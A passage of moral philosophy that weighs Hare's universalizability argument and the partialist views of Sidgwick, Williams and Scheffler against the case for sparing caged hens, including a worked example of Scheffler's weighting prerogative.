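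Hare answers that "I" is not a purely descriptive word. To think of somebody in a hypothetical case as *me* is partly to take on their wants about what happens to them. On this reading, the reader has to consider what is happening to the hen and care about it as if it were happening to them, but doesn't have to believe that they could have been her. This avoids the exchange claim, but it weakens the argument somewhat. Hare wanted to show that logic and knowledge of the facts would make us impartial. But a torturer may know very well how much his victim wants him to stop, and it isn't clear that he is making a logical mistake if he doesn't want to stop too.

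A more modest version of Hare's argument avoids the impossible hypothetical. The reader could have been kept in a small space with painful legs and no understanding of why, as some prisoners and patients have been. If they say that nobody ought to do this to them, they have to explain why somebody may do it to the hen. Hare's requirement rules out the answer "because she is not me". If they answer "because she is not human", they have to defend the claim that species is a relevant difference. So this version raises the same question as Singer's argument and the choice of what the veil should hide.

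### Partiality after luck

Partialists, who think people may or should give extra weight to themselves and those close to them, can accept that nobody earned their place in the world. A mother knows that if she had conceived a month later, she would have had a different child and loved that child as much. Knowing this doesn't make her love the child she has any less, and nobody thinks it should. The same is true of self-concern. Sidgwick thought it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is therefore concerned with our own life in a special way. He never satisfactorily reconciled this with the point of view of the universe.

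Bernard Williams thought that some impartial reasoning misses what matters in our lives. He discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife *and* because morality permits a husband to save his wife in such situations, Williams said, he has had "one thought too many". In his lecture "The Human Prejudice", Williams defended a similar loyalty to our own species. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which to measure human importance. Human beings are important *to us*, and he saw nothing absurd in that. If well-meaning aliens concluded, perhaps correctly, that the universe would be better off without us, he said, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

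Williams may be right that we don't have to side with the aliens. But loyalty usually explains why we help some individuals before others, and much less often why we may harm the others. A father can buy shoes for his own daughter before a stranger's child, but he can't take the other child's shoes. Sparing a hen from a cage doesn't require people to choose between her and a member of their family, and the cage mostly saves them money. Williams did not think that loyalty to humans made animal suffering unimportant, and he accepted that we have to ask how we should treat animals.

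Samuel Scheffler gave partiality a more exact form in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), proposing that people have a prerogative to give their own interests more weight than an impartial calculation would. If we call this extra weight M, a person may refuse to do what is best overall as long as others lose no more than M times what the person would lose by doing it. Scheffler didn't say what M should be. It must be more than 1, or people would have no prerogative, but it can't be enormous, or they could do almost anything.

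He was writing about people, but we can apply his idea to the reform, which costs the human 2 and benefits each bird by 3. If there were only one bird, the human could refuse as long as M was at least 1.5, a modest degree of partiality. With 600 birds, the total benefit would be 1,800, so M would have to be at least 900. Someone who is sure they could never have been one of those birds, and who cares much more about their own life than about anyone else's, may still find it difficult to defend giving their own interests 900 times as much weight as a bird's.
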